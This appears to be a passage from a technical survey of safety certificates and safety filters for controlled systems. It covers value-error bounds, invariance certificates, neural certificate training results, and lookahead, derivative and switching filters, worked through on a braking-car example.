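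Solanki and colleagues certified a bound of 0.243 in CARe, which shows how large such shifts can be. Their initial disc, where $g = p^2 + v^2 - 0.5$ is zero or negative, has a radius of 0.71. The states with $g \le -0.243$ form a disc of radius 0.51, with about half the area of the initial disc, and those with $g \le 0.243$ form a disc of radius 0.86, with about one and a half times its area. The slope of $g$ at the edge of the initial disc is 1.41, so the rule above predicts a shift of 0.17 in each direction, close to the actual shifts of 0.20 inward and 0.15 outward.

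The bound of 0.243 applies after the full horizon of one time unit, when the set is no longer a disc. At the start, only the 5% allotted to the end condition applies, and the two radii are 0.70 and 0.72. With the plot caption's radius of 0.25, the full bound of 0.243 would leave the inner set empty and give the outer disc a radius of 0.55.

Where $V^*$ is flat, a small error can move the edge by any distance. Replacing the car's margin $p$ with $p^3$ leaves the constraint unchanged but turns the value into $(p - v^2/2)^3$, whose slope is zero at the edge. An error of 0.001 then moves the edge by 0.1. Another valid margin is zero for all gaps from 0 to 10, negative below 0 and positive above 10. With this margin, a stationary car at gap 5 has $V^* = 0$ and is safe, but $V^* - 0.001$ is negative there and so excludes it from the safe set. For stationary cars, this error of 0.001 moves the edge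 from gap 0 to just above gap 10.

A value function can be flat even when $g$ is a signed distance, because the dynamics can also reduce the slope. Suppose a boat drifts towards the centre line of a channel, and its offset shrinks at a rate equal to the offset itself. Three time units later, it passes a post on the centre line and needs an offset of at least 0.05. For a starting offset $y$, the value is $ye^{-3} - 0.05$, with a slope of about 0.05. The boat is safe if it starts with an offset of at least 1.00, but an error of 0.01 in the value can move this threshold to between 0.80 and 1.21.

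Jones (2023), in *Sublevel Set Approximation in The Hausdorff and Volume Metric*, gives conditions under which the sets do converge in Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. In the sign convention used here, suppose a sequence of functions on a closed, bounded domain never exceeds $V^*$ and its largest error over the domain tends to zero. Then the sets where the functions are strictly positive converge to the set where $V^*$ is strictly positive.

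The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't give a distance for a particular $\varepsilon$. Jones also shows by counterexamples that none of the conditions can be dropped. The margin that is zero over a stretch of gaps shows why the inequalities must be strict. The functions $V^* - 1/n$ approach $V^*$ from below, but they all exclude the stationary car at gap 5, where $V^* = 0$.

A second theorem by Jones requires only that the average error tend to zero and that the functions stay at or below $V^*$ at every state. Under these conditions, the volumes of the mismatched regions vanish. Because of the second condition, a low average training error isn't enough on its own. A small mismatched volume also doesn't imply a small distance between the sets. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about reachable sets estimated from samples in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based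 Reachability*. An estimate can miss very little probability and still be far from the true set in places, such as at a thin spike. They rule this out by requiring the initial set to have no such thin parts, the sampling density to have a positive lower bound, and the dynamics to be Lipschitz.

### An outer enclosure that excludes nothing

The bracket around $K^*$ is useful only if the true value can exceed the error bound on one side of zero and fall below its negative on the other. In Solanki and colleagues' 2026 paper on values learned by reinforcement learning, it can't. The true value $V_\lambda$ is negative exactly where the system can reach the target, and their theorem gives the bracket

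$$\{W < -\varepsilon\} \;\subseteq\; \{V_\lambda < 0\} \;\subseteq\; \{W \le \varepsilon\}.$$

$V_\lambda$ adds up costs that are never positive, so $V_\lambda \le 0$. The value-error bound then gives $W \le V_\lambda + \varepsilon \le \varepsilon$ at every state, so the outer set $\{W \le \varepsilon\}$ is the whole domain. The theorem is correct, but its outer containment is trivial because every set of states lies in the domain.

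A better network or a smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't change this, because the argument holds for every $\varepsilon \ge 0$. Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, because any threshold below $\varepsilon$ could exclude states that belong in the set. If the system can only just reach the target from a state, the true value there is slightly below zero, so the network's value can be almost $\varepsilon$.

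In their experiment, the whole domain happens to be the correct set, because the system has the car's dynamics and no time limit, so it can reach the target from every state. The inner set is too small. If the system needs time $\tau$ to reach the target from a state, the value there is at least $-0.5e^{-\tau}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even a perfect network would therefore place a state in the inner set only if the system can reach the target from it within about 1.6 time units. From rest at position 2, reaching the target takes at least 1.7, so the inner set excludes this state.

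The discounted margin of El-Hajj and colleagues has the same problem over an infinite horizon, where no state has a positive value if the margin is bounded. Over a finite horizon, safe states have positive values, but these can be tiny. With a discount rate of 1 and a horizon of 5, a state whose margin stays at 1 has a value of 0.0067, so an error bound of 0.1 can't distinguish it from an unsafe state. An undiscounted $V^*$ avoids this, since for a stationary car it equals the gap.

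### One-sided claims

A proof of safety needs only one side of a value-error bound. If $W \le V^*$ wherever $W \ge 0$, then every state with $W \ge 0$ is in $K^*$, and the threshold doesn't need to be raised above zero. How far $W$ lies below $V^*$ affects only how many safe states it leaves out.

Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, compute a lower bound of this kind on a grid. For each cell and each control, they calculate a set that contains every possible next state. Assuming the worst next state at every step gives a lower bound on the value. The bound remains valid if the algorithm tries only some of the available controls, because the others could only raise the best value. An upper bound has to account for every available control, so they provide one only when the set of controls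 is finite. They point out that ordinary grid solvers generally don't account for discretisation error, so a solution from such a solver isn't a proof either. They tested their method on systems with up to five state variables.

However, $W \le V^*$ does not imply invariance. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the rippled function gives $V^* - \varepsilon(1 - \sin kp)$, which never exceeds $V^*$. Its claimed region is still the one that the car at gap 2 and speed 2 had to leave.

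A one-sided differential inequality gives both containment and invariance. For a differentiable $W$ that doesn't depend on time, the conditions are

$$W(x) \le g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_u \nabla W(x)\cdot f(x,u) \ge 0 \qquad \text{wherever } W(x) \ge 0.$$

Jang and Xiao restate this classical result for functions that also depend on the remaining time, and prove it by following one trajectory. $W$ never decreases under the greedy control, so the system stays in the claimed region. The margin is at least $W$ at every moment, so the constraint holds. If $W$ depends on the remaining time, the guarantee lasts only until the end of the horizon.

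These conditions are stricter than those for an invariance certificate, which involve only the signs of $W$ and $g$ and the rate of change at the edge. The stricter conditions ensure that, for every threshold $c \ge 0$, the system can stay in the region $\{W \ge c\}$, where the margin is at least $c$. Hence $V^* \ge c$ wherever $W \ge c$, so $W \le V^*$ throughout the claimed region.

The function therefore also gives a lower bound on the distance from danger. At gap 10 and speed 2, $p - v^2$ equals 6, so the greedy control keeps the car at least 6 from the wall. Under full braking, the car gets no closer than 8. The function $100V^*$ is a valid certificate but fails the stricter test because it exceeds the margin.

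The inequality still doesn't limit how far $W$ lies below $V^*$. The function $p - 10v^2$ also satisfies it, and is 38 too low at speed 2. But Jang and Xiao prove that, without a disturbance, functions satisfying the two conditions can come arbitrarily close to $V^*$ at any given safe state. Jones and Peet (2019) use an earlier version of this approach in *Relaxing The Hamilton Jacobi Bellman Equation To Construct Inner And Outer Bounds*. They enclose a reachable set using polynomials below and above the true value function, and minimise the average difference between the two.

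The average of two functions that never exceed $V^*$ also never exceeds $V^*$, but the average of two functions that satisfy the differential inequality may violate it. Suppose one function rises when a vehicle steers left around a post and the other rises when it steers right. These slopes cancel in the average, so steering may no longer stop the average from falling. Taking the larger of the two values at each state avoids this, because the vehicle can steer according to whichever function is larger. Jang and Xiao therefore give their network several outputs and take the maximum.

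Jang and Xiao train the network to label as large a region as possible as safe, with a penalty wherever the differential inequality fails. They tested it on a simplified car with three state variables in nine obstacle layouts with at most six obstacles nearby. The labeled region covered between 96.7% and 99.9% of the true safe set. When they compared it with a grid solution, they found no unsafe states in the region beyond the grid's tolerance, and no simulated run ended in a collision. Failures did occur in more crowded layouts, where the method merges obstacles. They do not claim a formal guarantee, because training only penalizes violations of the inequality and no verifier has checked that it holds at every state.

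## How much of the safe set a valid certificate keeps

Over gaps $p$ and speeds $v$ from 0 to 2, the certificate $p - v^2$ keeps about 71% of the car's largest safe set. The largest safe set, $p \ge v^2/2$, has an area of 2.67 in this range, and the set $p \ge v^2$ has an area of 1.89. A verifier accepts any valid certificate of the form $p - cv^2$, but the share of the safe set it keeps is $1/\sqrt{2c}$, so $p - 5v^2$ keeps only 32%.

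The percentage also depends on the chosen range of states. If the gaps run up to 10 instead of 2, $p - v^2$ keeps 93% of the safe states, because most of the added states are far from the wall. The certificate loses a larger share of the safe states at high speeds. In the original square, it keeps 91% of the safe states with speeds below 1 and none with speeds above 1.41.

### Why regions shrink during training

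Retraining on counterexamples tends to remove safe states along with unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest this happens because, when a state's successor is outside the region, the correction raises $W$ at the successor only relative to $W$ at the state, so both values can fall.

Mistakes also spread backwards along trajectories. Suppose the policy brakes at half strength and retraining has wrongly excluded stationary cars at gaps between 0.9 and 1.1. Every approaching car that would stop at one of these gaps now leaves the claimed region, so it becomes a counterexample even though it is safe. If retraining removes these cars too, the region loses about 11% of its area in the square, although the original mistake affected almost no area.

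Yang and colleagues call their remedy entering-state regularisation. In each iteration, they sample 1,000 random states, select those outside the region whose margin and value at the successor are both at least 0.01, and raise $W$ there. They keep this reserve of 0.01 because raising a network's value at one state also raises it at nearby states, where the policy may not lead into the region. The selection can still be wrong during training, since later corrections may remove the successor from the region.

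This rule can't recover every safe state, because it adds only states from which the policy enters the region. It misses any state from which the policy stays safe outside the region forever. For example, if the state of a car standing still at gap 1 is wrongly excluded, the rule never adds it because the car stays there, although the network may recover it by generalising from neighbouring states. This matters less if the policy steers the system from every safe state towards one resting position and the region contains the states around that position.

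An older remedy raises $W$ at random states throughout the domain, including unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues compared both remedies against no regularisation on the nine tasks of their benchmark, Cersyve-9. The table gives the true feasible rate, the percentage of sampled safe states that the final network marks as safe. A state counts as safe if the fixed policy violates no constraint in 100 steps.

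| Task | No regularisation | Random states | Entering states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 89.7 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Pendulum | 85.6 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| Unicycle | 67.1 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Lane keeping | 65.1 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Quadrotor | 87.2 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Cart-pole | 1.4 | 20.7 | 40.4 |
| Point mass | 18.0 | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| Robot dog | 65.9 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| Robot arm | 0.0 | 40.5 | 40.3 |

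Without regularisation, the robot arm's region became empty after 3,500 training iterations. Training with entering states took 25,200 iterations and kept 40% of the safe states. Training with random states kept almost the same share but took 79,300 iterations.

Regularisation clearly helps, but the evidence that entering states work better than random ones is weaker. Entering states gave a larger region on seven tasks, but the gain was less than one percentage point on three of them, and Yang and colleagues report only one result per task. The large gain was on the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the share almost doubled.

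Most of the shrinkage happens before the verifier runs. On the robot arm, the region shrank quickly while the search was still finding many counterexamples. After about 10,000 iterations few counterexamples were left, and later corrections hardly changed the region's size. Making the network easier to verify also shrinks the region. As Yang and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty that aligns neighbouring on-off patterns, the regions shrank slowly at first and then faster.

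### Training on whole regions of violations

Clement and colleagues changed how training finds counterexamples. They draw random states, label each by whether it violates a certificate condition, and train an ensemble of decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the domain into boxes. They then combine the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating, aiming to cover a chosen fraction of the violating volume with high confidence.

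Training then samples states from these boxes and checks each one directly, so a box that also contains valid states wastes samples but doesn't corrupt the training data. If the boxes yield too few violations, the method searches near the violations it already has. The boxes only guide training, and the mixed-integer verifier provides the final proof.

Clement and colleagues compared this method with that of Yang and colleagues on four Cersyve-9 tasks and a new task in which a one-tenth-scale model race car has to avoid obstacles. All the value networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true feasible rate over three runs, and the mean total time. Clement and colleagues report training five certificates from three random initialisations, but their averages cover three runs.

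| Task | Earlier method (%) | Enumeration (%) | Earlier time (s) | Enumeration time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9 ± 0.2 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 94.3 ± 1.2 | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Race car | none within 150 minutes | 61.6 ± 10.5 | – | 1,729 |
| Cart-pole | 45.9 ± 4.7 | 45.0 ± 4.8 | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0 ± 8.3 | 69.9 ± 2.2 | 7,955 | 1,732 |

The robot arm's gain of 21 percentage points is much larger than the variation between runs. The gains on the pendulum and unicycle are below half a point, and the cart-pole's region shrank slightly, so the only consistent advantage is speed. The abstract nevertheless claims larger regions on all benchmarks.

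Part of the progress since the original benchmark comes from tuning. Clement and colleagues tuned the settings of both methods to maximise the feasible rate. The earlier method then reached 49% on the robot arm, up from the 40% that Yang and colleagues had reported.

Clement and colleagues isolated the effect of the boxes by replacing them with uniform random sampling and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. On the pendulum, random sampling still produced a certificate but needed about 1,930 iterations instead of 1,560. On the robot arm, it produced none within 5,000 iterations, while training with the boxes produced one after about 2,130. This fits the expectation that uniform samples rarely hit violations in six dimensions.

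The cart-pole certificates are formally valid but leave out more than half of the safe states. Clement and colleagues explain that the boundary of the violating set is curved, so axis-aligned boxes fit it poorly. This may explain why enumeration brought no gain, but it can't explain the low rate, since the earlier method uses no boxes and did no better. The choice of regularisation had a much larger effect in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, changing the cart-pole's rate from 1% to 40%.

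A larger network might also help, but the only test so far is on the pendulum. Doubling the width of both layers raised the rate from 97.3% to 97.9% with enumeration and lowered it slightly with the earlier search. The pendulum's rate had little room to improve, so this test is weak evidence about whether a larger network would help on the cart-pole.

### What the true feasible rate measures

The feasible rate estimates how much of one policy's safe region the certificate keeps. That region, where $V^\pi \ge 0$, can be much smaller than $K^*$. For a car that brakes at half strength, $p - v^2$ has a feasible rate of 100% because it includes every state from which this policy is safe, but it keeps only 71% of $K^*$ in the square. If the car brakes at a tenth of full strength, $p - 5v^2$ also has a feasible rate of 100% but keeps only 32% of $K^*$.

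The fraction of $K^*$ that a certificate keeps is the fraction of the policy's region that the certificate keeps times the fraction of $K^*$ that the policy's region covers. With the half-strength policy and $p - 2v^2$, each fraction is 71%, so the certificate keeps half of $K^*$. Better training can increase only the first fraction, since increasing the second requires a better policy. The feasible rate is therefore suitable for comparing two training methods with the same policy, as Clement and colleagues do, but not for comparing certificates that rely on different policies.

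The 100-step limit introduces another error. If a policy never brakes, a car that starts at a gap of 2 and approaches at speed 0.1 hits the wall after 20 time units. The simulation's 100 steps of 0.1 cover only 10 time units, so the test counts the starting state as safe. A valid certificate excludes this state, and the test wrongly counts the exclusion as a loss. Stopping the simulation early can therefore only lower a valid certificate's measured rate. Yang and colleagues consider 100 steps long enough in most cases.

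Random sampling adds little uncertainty to the volume estimate. Clement and colleagues draw 100,000 states uniformly, and even if only a tenth of them were safe, the standard error would be at most half a percentage point. The cart-pole results vary by almost five points between runs, so the initialisation of the network matters far more. But a precise estimate is not a proof, and it gives only a total volume, not the location of the missing states.

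Volumes are also hard to compare across dimensions. A region with the same shape as the true safe set but about 6% smaller in every direction loses 11% of the volume in two dimensions and 30% in six. The robot arm's rate of 70% is therefore compatible with a fairly close fit. By the same calculation, the cart-pole's rate of 45% in four dimensions corresponds to a region 18% smaller in every direction.

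### Proving that little is missing

Proving that a certificate keeps most of $K^*$ requires showing that most of the states outside its region are lost, meaning no control can keep the system safe from there. Showing that the backup policy fails from these states is not enough, because a different policy might succeed.

The upper side of a value-error bound can prove this, because it places $K^*$ inside $\{W \ge -\varepsilon\}$. The corrected region $\{W \ge \varepsilon\}$ therefore keeps at least the fraction

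$$\frac{\text{volume of } \{W \ge \varepsilon\}}{\text{volume of } \{W \ge -\varepsilon\}}$$

of $K^*$. Suppose that a network happens to equal the car's $V^*$ exactly, but the proved error bound is 0.1. In the square, the two sets have areas of 2.47 and 2.84, which proves that the corrected region keeps at least 87%. It actually keeps 93%.

The upper bound on the area of $K^*$ can also come from a different function than the certificate. The finite-horizon value is never below $V^*$, so any state where it is negative lies outside $K^*$. With a horizon of one second, the states where the car's value is zero or positive cover an area of 2.83 in the square, so $p - v^2$ must keep at least 67% of $K^*$. The true figure is 71%.

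A finite horizon can overestimate the safe set, which makes it too optimistic for a safety claim. When used to measure conservatism, though, it can only understate the fraction of the safe set that a certificate keeps. The same holds for the discounted value of Fisac and colleagues. A loose error bound still proves little about that fraction. For the initial disc in CARe, the bound of 0.243 that Solanki and colleagues certified would give an inner disc with only about a third of the area of the outer one.

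A separate certificate for lost states is another option. For the car, let $D = p - v^2/2$ and start from an approaching car with $D < 0$. For any acceleration $u$,

$$\dot D = -v - vu = -v(1+u) \le 0,$$

so $D$ stays negative while the car approaches. If the car ever stopped, its gap would equal $D$, which is negative, so it must have hit the wall first. This proves that every state below the parabola is lost.

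In general, showing that the system can't leave a set outside the certificate's region doesn't prove that the set is unsafe, because the system might stay there without ever violating the constraint. The proof must also show that a violation occurs within a finite time. A function $T(x)$ that is positive before the violation and falls by at least one per unit of time under every control can show this. For a car with gap $p$ and speed $v$ that can no longer avoid a crash, $T = v - \sqrt{v^2 - 2p}$ works. At gap 1.6 and speed 2, $T$ is about 1.11, so the car crashes within about 1.11 time units, whatever the driver does.

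If there is no disturbance, a verifier can check such a proof in discrete time more directly than a certificate with a free control. A counterexample is a state and a control for which the successor leaves the lost set or $T$ falls too little, so the verifier can search for both in a single feasibility problem. The verified domain must contain every state a lost system can still reach before the violation, including those a car reaches by accelerating towards the wall.

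Interval methods can compute a set that contains $K^*$ without a neural network. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (Li and Liu, 2016) studies discrete-time systems with a finite number of control modes. Its algorithm divides a bounded set of allowed states into boxes. For each box and mode, interval arithmetic gives an enclosure of all possible next states. The algorithm removes a box if the enclosures for all modes lie completely outside the current set, because every mode then leads to a state that is forbidden or already proved unsafe.

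The algorithm splits undecided boxes until they reach a minimum width and then keeps them. It stops when a pass removes nothing. Li and Liu prove that the remaining set contains the largest controlled invariant set and converges to it as the minimum width tends to zero. Dividing the volume of a certificate's region by the volume of this outer set therefore gives a proved lower bound on the share of the largest controlled invariant set that the certificate keeps. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the dimension, as with grids.

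The outer set can't replace the certificate. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) notes that such outer approximations aren't invariant and are therefore of little use for designing a controller. Outer sets estimated from data don't provide a proof either. *Computing controlled invariant sets from data using convex optimization* (2019) uses half of the data to compute a set and the other half to correct it. The corrected set contained the true one in every numerical test, but only a probabilistic guarantee is possible without further assumptions.

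Some algorithms guarantee in advance that their invariant set is nearly as large as possible. For linear systems with disturbances, *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) proves that, with a suitable setting, the computed set contains every robust invariant set that satisfies slightly tighter constraints. If such a guarantee held for the car with the wall moved forward by 0.1, the computed set would contain at least 93% of $K^*$ in the square.

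*Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) gives a related guarantee for systems in which the control enters linearly. Its algorithm returns an empty set only if the controller cannot maintain any invariant set with a given reserve. Neural training has no such guarantee. Yang and colleagues say their method may return an empty region even when a large valid one exists.

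### Comparing with a grid solution

In low dimensions, comparing a certificate with a grid solution for $V^*$ can show which safe states the certificate leaves out. Adding a grid solution for $V^\pi$ separates the states lost because of the policy from those lost because of the network. Yang and colleagues plot such a comparison for the double integrator, which has the car's dynamics with limits on position. Before retraining, the network's region extended beyond the true one, so the region could not be valid. The verified region lies slightly inside the true one and has a feasible rate of 94%.

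The same comparison would be most useful for the cart-pole. It has four state variables, so a grid with 100 nodes per variable would have 100 million nodes, fewer than the 159 million Wang and colleagues used for their simplified car. If the fixed policy's region covered nearly all of $K^*$, the missing states would be due to training and the network. If it covered only a small part, even a perfect certificate for that policy would be very conservative.

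An ordinary grid solution is still an approximation. Solanki and colleagues point out that creases in the value function cause numerical errors and that the required grid resolution is hard to predict. Solving the problem again on a finer grid shows whether the estimated share is stable. States whose values are closer to zero than the numerical error remain undecided, and in higher dimensions this thin layer can contain a large part of the volume the comparison is meant to measure.

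## What a safety filter needs from its certificate

The size of the claimed region affects how often a safety filter intervenes, but whether the filter prevents accidents depends on how it uses $W$. A guarantee that makes one filter design safe can be useless for another. A lookahead filter predicts the next state and hands over to a backup policy if that state lies outside the claimed region. A derivative filter limits how fast $W$ may fall. A switching filter lets the controller run until the state reaches the edge of the region, then applies the greedy control.

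### Predicting the next state

Suppose a controller proposes the action $u_t$ at state $x_t$. The lookahead filter of Clement and colleagues applies

$$\tilde u_t = \begin{cases} u_t & \text{if } W(f(x_t,u_t)) \ge 0,\\ \pi(x_t) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is the backup policy. This filter is safe if $W$ is an invariance certificate for $\pi$, and the proof is by induction. Let $W(x_t) \ge 0$. If the filter passes the proposed action, then $W(x_{t+1}) \ge 0$ because the filter has just checked it. If the filter runs the backup policy, then $x_{t+1} = f_\pi(x_t)$, and $W(x_{t+1}) \ge 0$ by the invariance condition. Constraint satisfaction gives $g(x_{t+1}) \ge 0$ in both cases. A system that starts in the claimed region therefore stays there forever, whatever the controller proposes.

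Clement and colleagues write the invariance condition with strict inequalities, so it covers only states where $W$ is strictly positive. As written, it misses successors where $W$ is exactly zero, which the filter also passes. Their definition of a violation includes those states, so the strict signs are probably a misprint.

The filter must also reject every action whose successor lies outside the verified box. Checking that the backup policy keeps the state in the box doesn't cover the controller's own actions, which can take the state to a place where $W$ is positive but unverified.

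Suppose the car's filter uses the discrete certificate $W = p - v^2 - v\Delta$ with steps of $\Delta = 0.1$. At gap 4.5 and speed 2, $W = 0.3$. Coasting for one step lowers $W$ to 0.1, so the filter allows it. Coasting again would lower $W$ to $-0.1$, so the filter brakes fully instead, which raises $W$ back to 0.3. If the driver keeps trying to coast, the filter at first brakes every second step.

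### When the claimed region is not invariant

A lookahead filter can be safe even if the system can leave the region that $W$ marks as safe. Suppose we have proved that $W - \varepsilon \le V^\pi$ at every state, where $V^\pi$ is the value of the backup policy $\pi$. If the filter passes an action only when the successor has $W \ge \varepsilon$, and otherwise runs $\pi$, then the system is safe forever from every state with $W \ge \varepsilon$.

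The proof tracks $V^\pi$ instead of $W$. Initially, $V^\pi(x_0) \ge W(x_0) - \varepsilon \ge 0$. Suppose $V^\pi(x_t) \ge 0$. If the filter passes the action, the successor has $W \ge \varepsilon$ and hence $V^\pi \ge 0$. If the filter runs the backup policy, then $V^\pi(x_{t+1}) \ge V^\pi(x_t) \ge 0$. This holds because Yang and colleagues showed that the value never decreases under its own policy. Since the margin is never below $V^\pi$, the constraint always holds.

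For example, let the backup policy brake at half strength, so that $V^\pi = p - v^2$ for an approaching car, and let $W = V^\pi + 0.1\sin(\pi p/8)$. At gap 4 and speed 2, $V^\pi = 0$ and $W = 0.1$, which is just enough for the filter with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Half-strength braking then keeps $V^\pi$ at zero while the sine falls, so $W$ drops below 0.1 and an invariance check would fail. But the filter rejects any action whose successor has too low a value and keeps braking, and the car stops at the wall.

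The proof uses the bound only to show that every state the filter accepts is safe under $\pi$. For a filter with threshold $\theta$, this means that $V^\pi \ge 0$ wherever $W \ge \theta$. This condition is also necessary if the filter has to protect against every possible controller. If it fails at some state and the controller always proposes the action $\pi$ would take, the system follows $\pi$ from that state whether or not the filter intervenes, and violates the constraint. An invariance certificate and a one-sided bound on the error of $W$ relative to $V^\pi$ are two ways to prove this condition.

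The bound has to refer to the policy that the filter runs. If $W$ equals $V^*$ exactly, a car at gap 3 and speed 2 has $W = 1$, so the filter accepts the state. But a backup policy that brakes at half strength needs a gap of 4, so the car hits the wall at speed 1. A bound relative to a discounted or finite-horizon value of the policy doesn't help either, because neither value is below $V^\pi$ at any state.

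Policies that bring the system to rest are an exception. If the backup policy always reaches a resting state within time $T$, and the margin then stays constant, the policy's value over the horizon $T$ equals $V^\pi$. For example, half-strength braking stops a car from any speed up to 4 within 8 time units. A verifier can then bound the residual over that horizon, using the policy's rate $\nabla W \cdot f(x,\pi(x))$ in place of the Hamiltonian.

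*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) uses sampling to find a suitable threshold. It defines $\delta$ as the largest learned value among starting states from which the policy induced by the learned function is unsafe. All states with higher values are therefore safe under that policy, and no lower uniform threshold guarantees this. Computing $\delta$ exactly is a difficult optimisation problem, so the method obtains a bound that holds with high confidence, which is weaker than a proof.

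### Limiting how fast the value falls

The derivative filter chooses the control closest to the controller's proposal $u_{\text{nom}}$ among those that don't lower $W$ too quickly:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla W(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha W(x),$$

with a constant $\alpha > 0$. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed filters of this kind with cars in mind. If the control enters the dynamics linearly, the constraint is linear in $u$, and the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program at each moment. This is the condition for control barrier functions with a linear function of $W$ on the right, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), and the linear form makes the proof short.

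Along a trajectory that obeys the constraint, $\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t} W\big) = e^{\alpha t}(\dot W + \alpha W) \ge 0$, so

$$W(x(t)) \ge e^{-\alpha t}\, W(x(0)).$$

If $W$ starts at zero or above, the inequality keeps it there, so the system stays in the claimed region, where it satisfies the safety constraint. If the inequality can also be met outside that region, it pushes a negative $W$ back towards zero after a disturbance, although the system may violate the safety constraint in the meantime.

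For the car with $W = p - v^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the filter requires $u \le (p - v^2 - v)/(2v)$. At speed 2, this limit tightens gradually as the gap closes. The filter permits any acceleration at gap 10 and none at gap 6. It requires at least quarter-strength braking at gap 5 and half-strength at gap 4, the edge of the region.

The proof assumes that the optimisation has a solution at every state in the region. An invariance certificate doesn't guarantee this, because it restricts the rate only at the edge. For example, the boat that drifts towards the centre line of a channel has an offset $y$ that shrinks at rate $y$, so it never crosses the line, and $W = y$ is a valid certificate for staying on one side. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the filter requires $W$ to change at a rate of at least $-0.5y$, but $W$ always changes at rate $-y$, so there is no solution at any positive offset. With $\alpha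 = 1$, there is always a solution. For this design, the verifier must therefore check the rate condition throughout the claimed region, with the $\alpha$ that the filter will use.

If some control can always keep a function from decreasing, the function passes this check for every $\alpha$. The exact value function has this property wherever it has a gradient. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) use this property to show that an operator can change $\alpha$ while the machine is running. Functions that satisfy Jang and Xiao's one-sided differential inequality also have this property.

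ReLU networks need an additional rule at their kinks, where the gradient depends on the side from which the state approaches. Zhang and colleagues let the filter choose one of the adjoining linear pieces. The control must keep the state in that piece and satisfy the derivative constraint with that piece's gradient. The filter solves one quadratic program per piece and uses the solution closest to the controller's proposed input.

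### Switching at the edge

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a switching filter around a learning controller. In continuous time, the filter only needs to act at the edge of a closed region, because the state can't leave the region without crossing its edge. The paper's filter uses the exact value function, but under mild conditions an invariance certificate that passes the boundary test is enough.

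To prove this, let $r(x) = \max_u \nabla W \cdot f(x,u)$ be the rate under greedy control. The boundary test gives $r \ge 0$ on the edge. Suppose that $\nabla W$ is nonzero on the edge and that $\nabla W$ and the velocities are Lipschitz in the state. Then $r$ can't change abruptly, so at a state just outside the region, where $W = -m$, the rate is at least $-Cm$ for some constant $C$. The shortfall $m$ therefore grows at a rate of at most $Cm$ under greedy control. Because $m$ starts at zero, this bound keeps it at zero, so the state never leaves the region.

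Real filters check the state only at intervals. At speed 2, a driver who accelerates fully can lower $V^*$ by 0.41 within 0.1 time units, so a filter that checks every 0.1 time units and waits for $V^* \le 0$ may act too late. Switching once $V^* \le 0.41$ covers the delay. In a simulation by Borquez and colleagues, a blimp using their switching filter slightly penetrated spherical obstacles because the value was already negative when the filter acted. They attribute this to the finite time step and grid resolution.

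The derivative filter kept a positive distance throughout with both $\alpha = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, but with $\alpha = 0.75$ the blimp took a long, winding detour. Borquez and colleagues recommend a derivative filter with a large $\alpha$, which interferes almost as little as a switching filter but avoids its abrupt, last-minute corrections.

### A small error that misleads greedy control

A value-error bound to $V^*$ protects neither the switching filter nor the derivative filter, because both rely on the gradient of $W$. For an approaching car, let

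$$W = V^* + 0.01\sin(200v).$$

The error is at most 0.01 everywhere. The rate of change is

$$\nabla W \cdot f = -v + u\,\big(2\cos(200v) - v\big),$$

so the greedy control brakes when the bracket is negative and accelerates when it is positive. At $v \approx 0.979$ the bracket is zero. At slightly higher speeds it is negative and the car brakes, while at slightly lower speeds it is positive and the car accelerates. The greedy control therefore holds the speed at 0.979 until the car hits the wall.

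Suppose a driver approaches at speed 0.98 and the filter switches when $W$ falls to 0.01, the corrected threshold for this error. The gap is then 0.481, and full braking needs only 0.480. But the greedy control holds the speed at 0.98 instead of braking to a stop, and the car hits the wall about half a time unit later. A higher threshold doesn't help, because the control would hold the same speed even from a gap of 5. If the car arrives at speed 3, the filter brakes correctly until the speed falls to 1.98, then stays at that speed.

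The derivative filter also fails on this function. Where the bracket is zero, the control has no effect on the rate of change of $W$, and $W$ falls at a rate of 0.98. At those states, the constraint has no solution if $W$ is below $0.98/\alpha$.

A lookahead filter with full braking as its backup policy is safe with the same $W$. Full braking has value $V^*$, so $W - 0.01 \le V^\pi$, and the filter needs only the threshold $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The error bound establishes that a state is safe, and the backup policy supplies the action that keeps it safe. Greedy control has to choose its action using $W$ itself, and the error bound doesn't guarantee that this action is safe.

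### What a certified residual adds

A certified residual excludes ripples like this one. At the speed where the car gets stuck, the Hamiltonian is $-0.98$, so no verifier could prove a residual bound below 0.98. If a verifier has proved the bounds $\varepsilon_1$ on the end condition and $\varepsilon_2$ on the equation, as Solanki and colleagues did in CARe, a switching filter can use the threshold

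$$\theta(t) = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 (T-t).$$

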